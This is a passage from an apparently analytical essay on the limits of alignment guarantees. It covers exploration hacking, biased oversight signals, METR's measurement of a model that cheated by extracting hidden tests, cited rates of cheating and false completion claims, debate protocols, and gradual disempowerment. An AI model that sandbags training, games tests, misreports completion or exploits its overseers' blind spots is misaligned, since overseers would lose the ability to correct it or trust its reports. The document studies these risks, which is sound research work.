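Christiano's definitions make the small assumption that the system sometimes acts at random so that trainers can compare its options. Reinforcement learning depends on this because it can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries. In one common method, the system attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. If eight attempts all earn 0.3, every difference is zero and the system learns nothing from the rewards. If one of them earns 1 instead, its reward is about 0.61 above the average, and training makes that approach more likely.

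A system could exploit this by never trying the behaviour that its trainers want to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. In the crudest form, the system avoids every high-scoring approach and training appears to have failed. It might instead improve a little but stop well short of its ability. Or it might earn high rewards only by means that preserve its existing preferences, in which case the training record would look like a success.

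A perfect signal does not solve this problem. Suppose the system tries the better of two approaches with probability $p$, that a single parameter $z$ controls this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and that the better approach earns $\Delta$ more. The slope of the expected reward is then

$$\Delta \, p\,(1-p)$$

At $p = 1/2$ the slope is $\Delta/4$. At $p = 10^{-6}$ it is 250,000 times smaller, although the system has far more room to improve. Convexity fails here too, because the surface is almost flat far from the best point. Grading each attempt more accurately would not change this.

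Jang and colleagues tested whether a language model could resist training in this way. They trained an openly available model to underperform on chosen tests of coding and biological knowledge, then tried to restore its performance with reinforcement learning. Models given only a little of the initial training recovered, but some given more of it stayed near their suppressed level while still performing well outside the context that triggered the underperformance. In one setup, scores on the targeted questions fell further even though the training rewarded correct answers. Only instructing a model to underperform did not produce lasting resistance.

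The same experiments suggest a remedy. Training the models on examples of good answers, which does not depend on what a model chooses to try, restored performance within ten training steps in one case and about 100 in another. Another AI model, acting as a monitor, could also tell the resisting models from those that were simply weak. Adding moderate random noise to the parameters gave a further sign of resistance, because it temporarily improved performance on the suppressed coding tasks while worsening it elsewhere.

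Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected. Their models reasoned openly about underperforming, and the narrow training that produced the behaviour was easy to disrupt. Good examples may also be unavailable for the tasks where they matter most, such as those that no person or trusted model can do well.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In one from 2024, researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, and reinforcement learning mostly recovered the hidden skills. In another 2024 experiment, models misbehaved only when a trigger appeared, and reinforcement learning without the trigger mostly failed to remove the misbehaviour. A 2025 comparison of ways to recover hidden skills found that further training generally worked better than prompting alone. The trigger result is the most troubling for the premise that continued training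 corrects mistakes, since the models were already behaving well on the inputs used for training.

None of these experiments shows that a model would resist training on its own initiative. Jang and colleagues therefore also examined leading models without such preparation. Given enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration, and did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in their instructions. The models could already reason about such a plan, so the main obstacle seemed to be their unwillingness to act on it. This is evidence that exploration hacking is possible, but it does not show how common it would be.

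Deliberate exploration hacking is a way of deceiving the overseers, so the worst-case property should rule it out. The correction premise therefore depends on the property, so a developer who could not establish the property would also have less reason to trust the training.

Training can also miss mistakes that the model has no plan to hide. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor's developers originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, so those failures were discarded instead of penalized. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

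A system can also miss a better option without any quirk in its reward. A power-grid controller might always follow the same cautious procedure because it has never tried another, and its record would contain no error to correct. The loss is at most $\rho$ on each decision, but it recurs until somebody shows the controller the alternative.

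## The accuracy of the signal that training relies on

Christiano's regret bound for the low-stakes setting assumes a perfect training signal, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* states this assumption explicitly when it relies on the bound. Real overseers make mistakes. Continued training averages out some of these mistakes, so they do little damage, but it teaches the system to repeat others.

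### Random and systematic error

Let $S_t(y)$ be the score that the overseer gives to output $y$ at step $t$, and let $e_t(y) = S_t(y) - U_t(y)$ be the error in that score. As before, $y_t$ is the system's decision and $y^*_t$ is the aligned system's. The true shortfall on one decision is then

$$U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t) = \left[S_t(y^*_t) - S_t(y_t)\right] + \left[e_t(y_t) - e_t(y^*_t)\right]$$

The first bracket is the shortfall in the scores, which training can reduce. The second is how much the overseer overrates the system's choice relative to the aligned one. This amount can't be measured during training because the true values aren't available.

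If the errors are random, the second bracket is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. In the invented example of 100 million decisions, each decision carries $10^{-8}$ of the total value. Suppose every score is off by a tenth of that, up or down with equal chance. The errors largely cancel, typically adding up to about 0.00001 of the total value. Noisy scores slow training down, but they don't push the system in any particular direction.

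A systematic error has the same sign every time. If the overseer overrates the system's choice by $b$ on each decision, the second bracket adds

$$b \times T$$

to the loss. With $b = 10^{-10}$, or 1% of a decision's value, that comes to 0.01. With $b = 10^{-9}$, it comes to 0.1. Retraining more often cannot remove this loss, because it only shrinks the first bracket.

Suppose an accounting agent can put a fraction $x$ of its effort into making its reports look tidy, and the true value of a report is $1 - x^2$. The overseer is slightly impressed by tidiness and scores the report at $1 - x^2 + 0.2x$. Training settles at $x = 0.1$, where the score peaks at 1.01 but the true value is 0.99. Each report therefore loses 1% of its value, which is the smaller $b$ above. An aligned agent with $x = 0$ would have scored only 1.00, so the trained agent would look better to the developers than an aligned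 one.

Systematic error in the signal matters more the longer a system runs. In the running example, the correction bound $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ grows with the square root of the number of decisions, while $bT$ grows linearly. The two are equal at 100 million decisions if $b = 10^{-10}$, and at 1 million if $b = 10^{-9}$. Beyond that point, the bias in the signal can do more harm than slow learning.

Asking more people, like having copies of a system vote, reduces only random error. If three graders each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If a shared misconception leads all three to make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction for a procedure that consults a human judge. Repeating a question enough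 times can overcome noise in the judge's answers, but if the judge is systematically wrong about it, the procedure has to ask different questions.

More careful judging might reduce $b$, but it takes time and so raises the latency $k$. Suppose that an audit cuts the bias from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-11}$ and makes the delay ten times longer. The total rises from 0.02 to about 0.1 on Christiano's looser bound, which makes the audit a mistake, but falls from about 0.01 to 0.002 on the tighter bound. Developers would therefore need to know which bound describes their system to decide how much delay to accept for greater accuracy.

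### Why accuracy on average is not enough

The bias $b$ is not a fixed property of the overseer, since it depends on which outputs the system produces, and training changes those.

Suppose an overseer judges almost everything perfectly but gives top marks to one in 10,000 of the bad outputs that an untrained system produces. An auditor who checked 1,000 of those outputs would find no mistake about 90% of the time. If the system then makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, it will produce about 80 outputs that fool the overseer, and each time, training will make similar outputs more likely. If those outputs have something in common that the system can learn, it may end up producing them on most decisions. The overseer would not have changed, but its error rate on the outputs it now sees would have risen from one in 10,000 to nearly 100%, and $b$ might have risen to most of a decision's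 value.

The signal premise therefore needs something stronger than a low error rate on typical outputs. Roughly, the quantity that has to be small is

$$b = \max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, e(x, f_\theta(x)) - e(x, y^*(x)) \,\right]$$

where the maximum covers every system that training on this signal could reach, and the average covers the decisions that such a system would face. This is a worst-case demand, and it sits inside the half of the argument that was supposed to need only averages.

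The accuracy required of the training signal is a weaker requirement than the one on the system's own behaviour. In a low-stakes setting, one misjudged decision does at most $\rho$ of damage, so an overseer can have blind spots as long as the system never finds them in training or rarely uses them. But developers cannot establish that an overseer meets even this weaker requirement by checking its judgements of the system's present outputs.

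### The overseer as a target

FAR.AI made a similar argument in 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most proposals for aligning a powerful system use a helper system to score it, check it or find its flaws. FAR.AI argued that these proposals fail if the main system can exploit the helper, and that helpers will be exploitable by default. It worried less about weaknesses in the main system, because an aligned system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, while a tricked helper can spoil the main system's alignment during training.

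FAR.AI rated each approach's risk by the main system's ability to exploit its helper and its incentive to do so. The incentive is high when the helper supplies the reward, because the main system can do well in training by fooling it. This rating applied both to ordinary training on a learned reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) and to more elaborate schemes in which AI systems assist the human judge. A tool that only inspects the finished system creates a weaker incentive, though there is some pressure to fool it if developers use its results to decide which training runs to keep. Imitating human demonstrations creates the least incentive, but FAR.AI expected it to reach only about human performance.

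The main system does not have to intend any of this. FAR.AI pointed out that the adversary may be a relatively stupid optimisation process such as gradient descent.

FAR.AI's best evidence that skill does not make a system robust came from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. A Go program should have been harder to exploit than a reward model, because withstanding an opponent is its whole purpose, whereas for a reward model it is one aim among several.

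Image recognition gave similar results. One of the best methods with a proven guarantee classified 77.8% of test images correctly under very small alterations, while the best ordinary accuracy was 91.0%. Under alterations three times larger, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if small losses were still possible.

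These results do not show that every overseer will fail. The Go opponent could play unlimited practice games against a fixed target, while developers can retrain an overseer when they notice that a system has fooled it. FAR.AI accepted that fresh human feedback helps, but saw a significant risk that the system would find new flaws faster than people could correct old ones, or would learn to trick the people too. The correction premise involves a similar race, but here the overseer has to keep up with the system.

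Nayebi is more pessimistic about the general problem. His slides for a 2025 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, describe reward hacking as inevitable when agents have limited computing power and tasks have very many possible states. This claim rests on a result that the time two parties need to reach approximate agreement about a set of tasks can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of states. The bound doesn't show how serious the errors will be, and Nayebi expects real agents to degrade gracefully. He advises concentrating oversight on the states that matter most, which suits a narrow safety property better than the wide range of ordinary work that the training signal has to cover.

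### Cheating in measurements of recent models

In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole.

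The result depended almost entirely on that rule, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defined cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one case, the model included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same software.

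METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. It may also overstate the model's ability, since any cheating that METR missed counts as success. METR found cheating in every attempt at several of the longer tasks, so leaving those attempts out removed all the data on these tasks.

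The gap between the first and last rows, a factor of about 24, is a rough indication of how much an overseer's treatment of cheating can matter. A grader that checked only the final results would give scores closer to the last row. Training on those scores would reward the cheating, while training on METR's stricter scores would penalise the part of it that METR caught. METR was measuring the model rather than training it, however, and it notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

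METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because if OpenAI could catch these cases, it would probably catch more worrying ones. METR credited this partly to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would push the model to hide its intentions. It also said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Christiano's warning about repeatedly training on whatever transparency tools find also applies here.

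Figures from other developers support the same conclusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, since the only honest answer is that the job cannot be done. The training signal has to reward that answer, but a test that checks only whether the code passes gives no credit for it.

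### Work that people judge badly

Cheating on a coding task is at least easy to recognise once somebody finds it. Bowkis and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, are more concerned about work that has no clear standard of success and that people judge in a systematically flawed way. Their main example is safety research, where experts have to judge whether the results of an experiment on one model apply to another, and may share the same wrong view.

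If developers train AI systems to do research using human approval as the training signal, the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some errors to be unlike human ones. For example, an AI system might name a test for deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers used to human mistakes might not look for that. They may also have less time for each result if AI systems produce far more research than people do.

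Human science has the same weakness but has still made progress. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Physics could recover because experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research lacks such a check, because the first clear sign that an assessment was too optimistic might be the deployment of a dangerous system.

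This objection is weaker for ordinary work in a low-stakes setting. If an accounting agent's flattering reports lead to bad budgets, somebody may eventually notice the missing money and change the scoring. Such real-world results are a second signal that does not share the overseer's bias. They take longer to arrive, and for some decisions, such as where to build a power station, they may take decades.

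When people cannot judge a task well, developers can train a system on related tasks that people can judge well and hope that the skill carries over. A system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this approach can only be as good as the existing tests, and that developers cannot check whether the skill has carried over if they cannot judge the harder task. They worry less about changes between training and use, partly because online training can deal with those. Online training helps a system keep up with new inputs but does not improve how its outputs are judged.

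### Debate between AI systems

The other approach is to improve the judgement itself. In debate, one AI system proposes an answer, a second attacks it, and a human decides who won. Both systems receive a reward based on the decision. The hope is that a dispute about one small point is easier to judge than the whole answer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large change to a software project. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author of the change traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a library call. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system uses a different version. The human judge then only has to check which version is installed.

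Each round of debate breaks a claim into smaller claims and picks one to pursue, so a very long argument can come down to a question that a person can answer. In theory, if the debaters play perfectly, have unlimited computing power, and can question copies of each other, a judge with modest resources can settle even problems whose solutions would be exponentially long to write out. Real debaters have limited computing power, which creates an opening for dishonesty.

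RSA-2048, a number whose prime factors nobody has published, gives a simple example. Suppose a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it is not. Alice splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false and has to choose one to challenge. Alice then splits that interval into ten, and so on. To win, Bob must keep choosing an interval that contains a factor, which he cannot do without factoring the number. Once he picks an interval without a factor, Alice is defending a true statement and wins.

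Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Both sides know it contains a flaw, but neither can find it. Alice need not know where the flaw is, so she can win without being cleverer than Bob. The problem first arose naturally in experiments with people, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think some debates may tend towards it. One earlier remedy required the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a human could check, which works but gives up most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

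### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do. He no longer points to the flaw. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The main steps are:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
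3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other. Alice gains if these new probabilities show an error in the direction she named, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

In the earlier example, exactly one of ten claims is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and gives all ten together a 0% chance. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, and a human then judges the claim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from obfuscation.

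Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, an honest Alice can earn a positive reward against any Bob, however powerful, if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and the argument is stable (explained below). The rewards grow from round to round, so she gains more when Bob is finally checked against the truth than she lost earlier to his lies. Second, for any strategy a dishonest Alice might use, some Bob with somewhat more computing power limits her average reward to about what her correct answers would earn.

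An argument is stable if small errors in its parts can cause only small errors in the conclusion. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors coincide, because a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong at once. This argument has a stability parameter $\rho$ of 4. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the cost of a decision.) A proof with 100 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of error and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error.

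The protocol rejects a true answer if Alice cannot find a stable argument for it. This errs on the side of safety but makes the protocol somewhat less useful. The definition of stability was also hard to get right. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the probability of each claim taken separately instead of conditional probabilities.

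The guarantee is demanding in both accuracy and computation. In an invented debate with five rounds of splitting, ten claims in each round and a stability parameter of 2, the theorem's assumptions must hold on at least 99.98% of questions to guarantee that Alice answers correctly 95% of the time. Ignoring constants, the upper limit on Bob's steps is about $10^{19}$ times the length of the question, while the full argument has only 100,000 pieces. Under this limit, debate takes less computation than reading the whole argument only when the argument is very deep. The limit comes from a proof, and a trained Bob might need far fewer steps, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

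Most of the computation goes into Bob's probabilities. He has to consider every combination of true and false claims, so ten claims give 1,024 combinations and 100 give about $10^{30}$. This makes it hard to account for correlated evidence, which Bowkis and colleagues see as an unsolved problem for methods like debate. Suppose someone thinks an AI system is equally likely to be scheming or not, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, it is still 33%. Bob's estimates can represent this dependence among a few claims, but quickly become impractical for a large body of research.

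### When the human judge is wrong

Debate also treats the final human judgement as true. The safety case built on debate explicitly assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people will actually judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers what happens if people are wrong on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting Bob override the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any errors on that fraction of questions. To stop Bob from adapting his overrides during the debate, the protocol uses a snapshot of him taken beforehand to decide whether to reject each answer.

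The error rate depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 0.1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If they steer every debate into that 0.1%, the judge is always wrong. The post concludes that a low error rate on natural questions does not establish safety. The same problem arises when training finds an overseer's rare mistakes, but here the mistakes are in the human judgments.

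Developers can run the trained debaters to see which questions they put to people, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those questions correctly. A commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ by experiment without known right answers to compare with. One suggestion was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise $\varepsilon$ until the system can no longer do useful work and then lower it slightly, which makes the safety margin about as large as it can be while the system remains useful.

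### Weaker judges and stronger systems

According to the safety case built on debate, debate between people or between language models has made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text that only the debaters could read. So far, experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage have not shown the same improvement. Missing information is easier to supply, because a debater can quote the relevant passage. A judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help, and overseers of highly capable systems will often be in that position.

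*Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show simple methods of assisted oversight working. It finds that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The earlier results are therefore reasonable evidence about people overseeing systems that know less than they do in some respects, but weak evidence about overseeing systems that know more.

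<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the theorem from "The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions", which the brief asked for. The researcher's note says that the paper was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and asks you to decide whether the authors' summary post may be used. That decision is still open, so I did not use the post. The pre-2025 figures on reward-model over-optimisation and on models trained to mislead their judges are also missing, because none of the pages supplied them. -->

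## How much harm acceptable behaviour can still do

Even with a perfect judge and prompt retraining, developers correct a mistake only after it has happened. The combined argument therefore also needs the recoverability premise, that people can survive any mistake the worst-case property permits. Christiano's narrower guarantee makes this premise harder to satisfy, because it counts honest mistakes of any size as acceptable behaviour.

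In his 2018 essay, Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities. A system that fails this way may behave erratically or end up serving an outside attacker. He accepted that in high-stakes situations such failures could threaten humanity's survival, as human incompetence could. Suppose an attacker tricks an accounting agent into paying a forged invoice. The agent has crossed no bright line, because it has deceived nobody, but the attacker will have chosen the most expensive mistake available. The premise therefore has to hold for the worst permitted mistake as well as the typical one.

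### The trade-off between narrowness and protection

Let $A_t$ be the set of acceptable outputs at step $t$. If the property holds, the most that one decision can lose, in terms of the utility $U_t$ from the regret bound, is

$$\rho_A = \max_t \; \max_{y,\,y' \in A_t} \left[\,U_t(y) - U_t(y')\,\right]$$

Each rule that developers add to the property removes outputs from $A_t$, so $\rho_A$ falls or stays the same. For a given system, though, the probability $p$ of a breach rises or stays the same, because there is one more rule to break. A rule against deceiving overseers is comparatively easy to guarantee, but it leaves nearly all the harmful mistakes in $A_t$.

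In the invented example, an average decision is worth $10^{-8}$ of the total. With a latency of 1,000 decisions, Christiano's regret bound $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ reaches 1, the whole value at stake, when $\rho$ is $10^{-7}$. A mistake of that size destroys ten decisions' worth of value, which is far from catastrophic, but the bound already gives no guarantee. The tighter version of the bound is still about 0.03 at that $\rho$, and reaches 1 when a mistake can destroy about 316 decisions' worth.

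The table shows how much harm the worst permitted mistake can do if the bound is to stay at 1% of the total. Harm is measured in multiples of the value of an average decision, and the unknown constant is again set to 1.

| Latency | Christiano's bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 decision | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 decisions | 0.1 | 3 |
| 1 million decisions | 0.01 (no better than without training) | 0.1 |

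Whether real mistakes stay within such limits depends on how they do their damage.

### One honest error with a very large effect

A power-grid controller could misread a faulty sensor, reroute current to protect the network, and destroy transformers that take a year to replace, then report everything it did. The safety property permits this, and retraining can only prevent it from happening again.

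Training before deployment can help if developers know which decisions matter most. Suppose one decision in a million matters a million times as much as each of the others. The 100 critical decisions in the example carry half of the total value. A training set of 100,000 decisions drawn at their natural frequency would probably contain none of them. If developers could recognise and simulate these decisions, they could make them half of the training set.

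A critic of Christiano's proposal raised the problem that some decisions matter more than others, and thought that sampling the important ones more often might handle it when people can predict which they are. Christiano replied that avoiding catastrophes was meant to keep the weights on rare decisions from growing too large. He conceded that it could not do so in general, and said he was focusing on failures he considered failures of alignment. The transformer accident is not one of those, so the narrow guarantee does not limit its weight.

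Testing for honest errors takes no fewer trials than testing for unacceptable ones. By the earlier formula, developers need about 10 billion clean trials to reduce the chance of one such accident in 100 million decisions to 1%. It helps that the system does not try to hide honest errors from testers, but Christiano's hope of finding malign failures by studying the intelligent parts of a network does not apply to errors such as misreading a sensor.

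### The same error in many copies

Retraining eventually stops an error that every copy of a system makes, but the damage depends on how many decisions the copies make first. The invented fleet described earlier makes 72 million decisions between daily updates. If a change in conditions made all of those decisions worthless, the fleet would lose 72% of the value at stake before its first correction, even though no single decision destroyed more than its own share.

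Losses can also grow faster than the number of errors. For example, 200 power plants might each be run by a copy of one controller, on a grid with enough reserves to replace ten of them. If an unfamiliar voltage reading leads every copy to disconnect its plant as a precaution, the first ten disconnections do almost no harm, but the eleventh blacks out the country. An operator who examined one controller would conclude that the stakes were low, because the grid can always lose one plant safely.

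*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the safety of AI agents, describes similar effects in software. Agents that call the same tools without coordinating can exhaust a shared resource, and agents that repeat a false claim to each other can reinforce it. An attacker who compromises one agent may reach the others through its messages. The survey also mentions agents that collude to get around constraints. The property would forbid this collusion if it meant evading the overseers, but it permits agents to exhaust a resource or reinforce a false claim by accident.

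Christiano described a larger cascade in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, their failures make the disturbance worse, and more systems then face conditions far from those they were trained in. Many of the systems seek influence for its own sake and stop cooperating once they care more about their position after the collapse than about keeping existing institutions happy. A working worst-case property would exclude those systems but not the ones that merely break. Christiano also expected frightened people to make the collapse worse.

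### Harm built from acceptable steps

Training also fails to prevent the 100-step disaster from the discussion of the regret bound, but for a different reason. All the harm occurs at the last step, so even a perfect signal gives the first 99 steps the maximum score. And with a latency of 1,000 decisions, a system could complete all 100 steps before training responded to any of them.

The critic who raised the problem of unequal importance gave a programming example of the same difficulty. One wrong character can ruin a program that was correct until then, but does no further harm to a program that already fails to run. The harm a step does depends on the steps before it, so a fixed score for each kind of step cannot be right.

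Whether the property helps depends on whether the system intends the disaster. If it does, it is pursuing an unintended goal, and hiding that from its overseers crosses a bright line, though an overseer who judges one decision at a time might never notice. If the system's steps add up to a disaster by accident, it crosses no such line. In Christiano's scenario of tiny changes, overseers who cannot understand the individual changes cannot tell whether the system intends the disaster.

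Agents already make a simple version of the accidental mistake. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that break a safety constraint given to them many turns earlier, with no attacker involved. It reports a rate of 11.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An agent that overlooks an instruction not to delete a backup can destroy the backup through an honest mistake.

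Shen and colleagues also prove a result about long runs. Let $h_t$ be the chance that the agent breaks the constraint at turn $t$, given that it has not yet done so. The chance that it gets through $N$ turns safely is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-h_t) \;\le\; e^{-(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_N)}$$

If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the agent will almost certainly break the constraint eventually, even if the risk falls every turn. For example, if the risk at turn $t$ is $1/t$ from turn 2 onwards, the agent gets through $N$ turns without a violation with probability $1/N$, or one in a thousand for 1,000 turns. If the risk is $1/t^2$ instead, the agent has a better than even chance of never breaking the constraint, however long it runs. The theorem applies only if the risk stays high enough, and how quickly it falls in real agents has to be measured separately.

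Monitors that examine each step separately miss much of this harm. *TRACE* (2026) gives three reasons. Only a few steps in a long record may show any sign of risk, the consequences may appear many steps later, and individually safe steps may be dangerous only in a particular order.

### Slow loss of human control

Some researchers worry that people could lose control of society even if no single AI decision did serious harm. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano notes that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. A police force that used trial and error to reduce complaints might first do so by policing better, and later by suppressing complaints. People would notice and improve the measure until improving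 it became too complicated for them and they automated that too. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

Here the training signal is flawed, so training makes the problem worse. The property rules out some of this behaviour, such as hiding police failures from the officials in charge, because that deceives the overseers. It may still allow manipulating customers if the overseer is the company selling to them. How much the property protects the public therefore depends on who counts as an overseer.

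In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would lose much of that income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Even people with the power to resist might fail, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent this.

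The regret bound does not measure this kind of loss, because an AI system makes the decisions on both sides of the comparison. Regret and the share of decisions made by people could both fall to zero. A truly aligned system that served people collectively would care about human influence and try to protect it. But companies buy systems to serve their own interests, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that hand more control to AI.

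The change could also become irreversible without any single irreversible decision. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then, he said, the collective system would be much more powerful than humans and could clearly stop them from undoing the change. Kulveit and colleagues point to an earlier loss, as people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because it still had the previous version, but a society that wanted to take its accounting back from AI systems might no longer have enough trained accountants.

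This is the most speculative of the four cases. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. A severe recession or a political backlash might instead slow AI development and give people time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues offer plausible mechanisms, but nobody has yet measured how strongly they reinforce each other.

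### A wider property

The most direct repair is for developers to forbid more, for example by adding a rule against irreversible actions or against risking more than a set amount without approval. In the running example, with $p = 0.001$ and $\rho = 10^{-7}$, the tighter bound gives a total expected loss of about 0.033. If a wider property cut $\rho$ to $10^{-9}$, the loss from ordinary mistakes would fall to about 0.0003. The wider property would then be better as long as $p$ stayed below about 0.032, so its guarantee could be about 30 times less reliable. This calculation understates the advantage because it treats any breach of the new rule as the loss of everything.

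Such a rule is hard to follow because it requires knowledge. A system can avoid lying to its overseers without knowing much about the world, but it cannot obey a rule against cutting power to hospitals unless it knows which lines feed them. Honest errors about consequences would violate the property, and Christiano thought it impossible to eliminate them in the worst case. Redwood's classifier failed at a rule of this kind, repeatedly missing injuries because it misread sentences.

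A wider rule also reduces usefulness, because almost every surgical incision is irreversible, and so are many payments. Researchers have looked for a measure of impact that is easy to specify and separates catastrophic plans from reasonable ones, but the separation is difficult. A rule that required approval in doubtful cases would avoid the need for a perfect measure, but it would interrupt people, and the approver would have to answer before it was too late to act.

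A cap on each decision works best against a single large error. It does not prevent the combined harm from 200 controllers that each stay under the cap, or a gradual transfer of control.

### A property of whole sequences

Developers could instead require every sequence of actions to be acceptable. Christiano's 2016 proposal already did something similar, because its oracle judged the transcript of a whole episode.

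Testing whole sequences need not take more decisions. If developers divide the 100 million decisions into 100,000 separate sequences of 1,000 each, they need about 100 million clean sequences to reach $p = 0.001$, or 100 billion decisions, the same as before. Judging is harder, though, because the overseer has to understand how 1,000 actions fit together, and the extra time raises the latency. Somebody also has to choose the sequence length, and the overseer could miss a disaster that takes 2,000 steps.

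The repair works best for constraints that people have written down. Shen and colleagues propose a defence, STAR-Guard, that restores the constraints that still apply, so that the agent proposes fewer unsafe actions. A fixed check then audits each action before the agent carries it out. The check can enforce an instruction given 500 turns earlier, but not a constraint that nobody stated.

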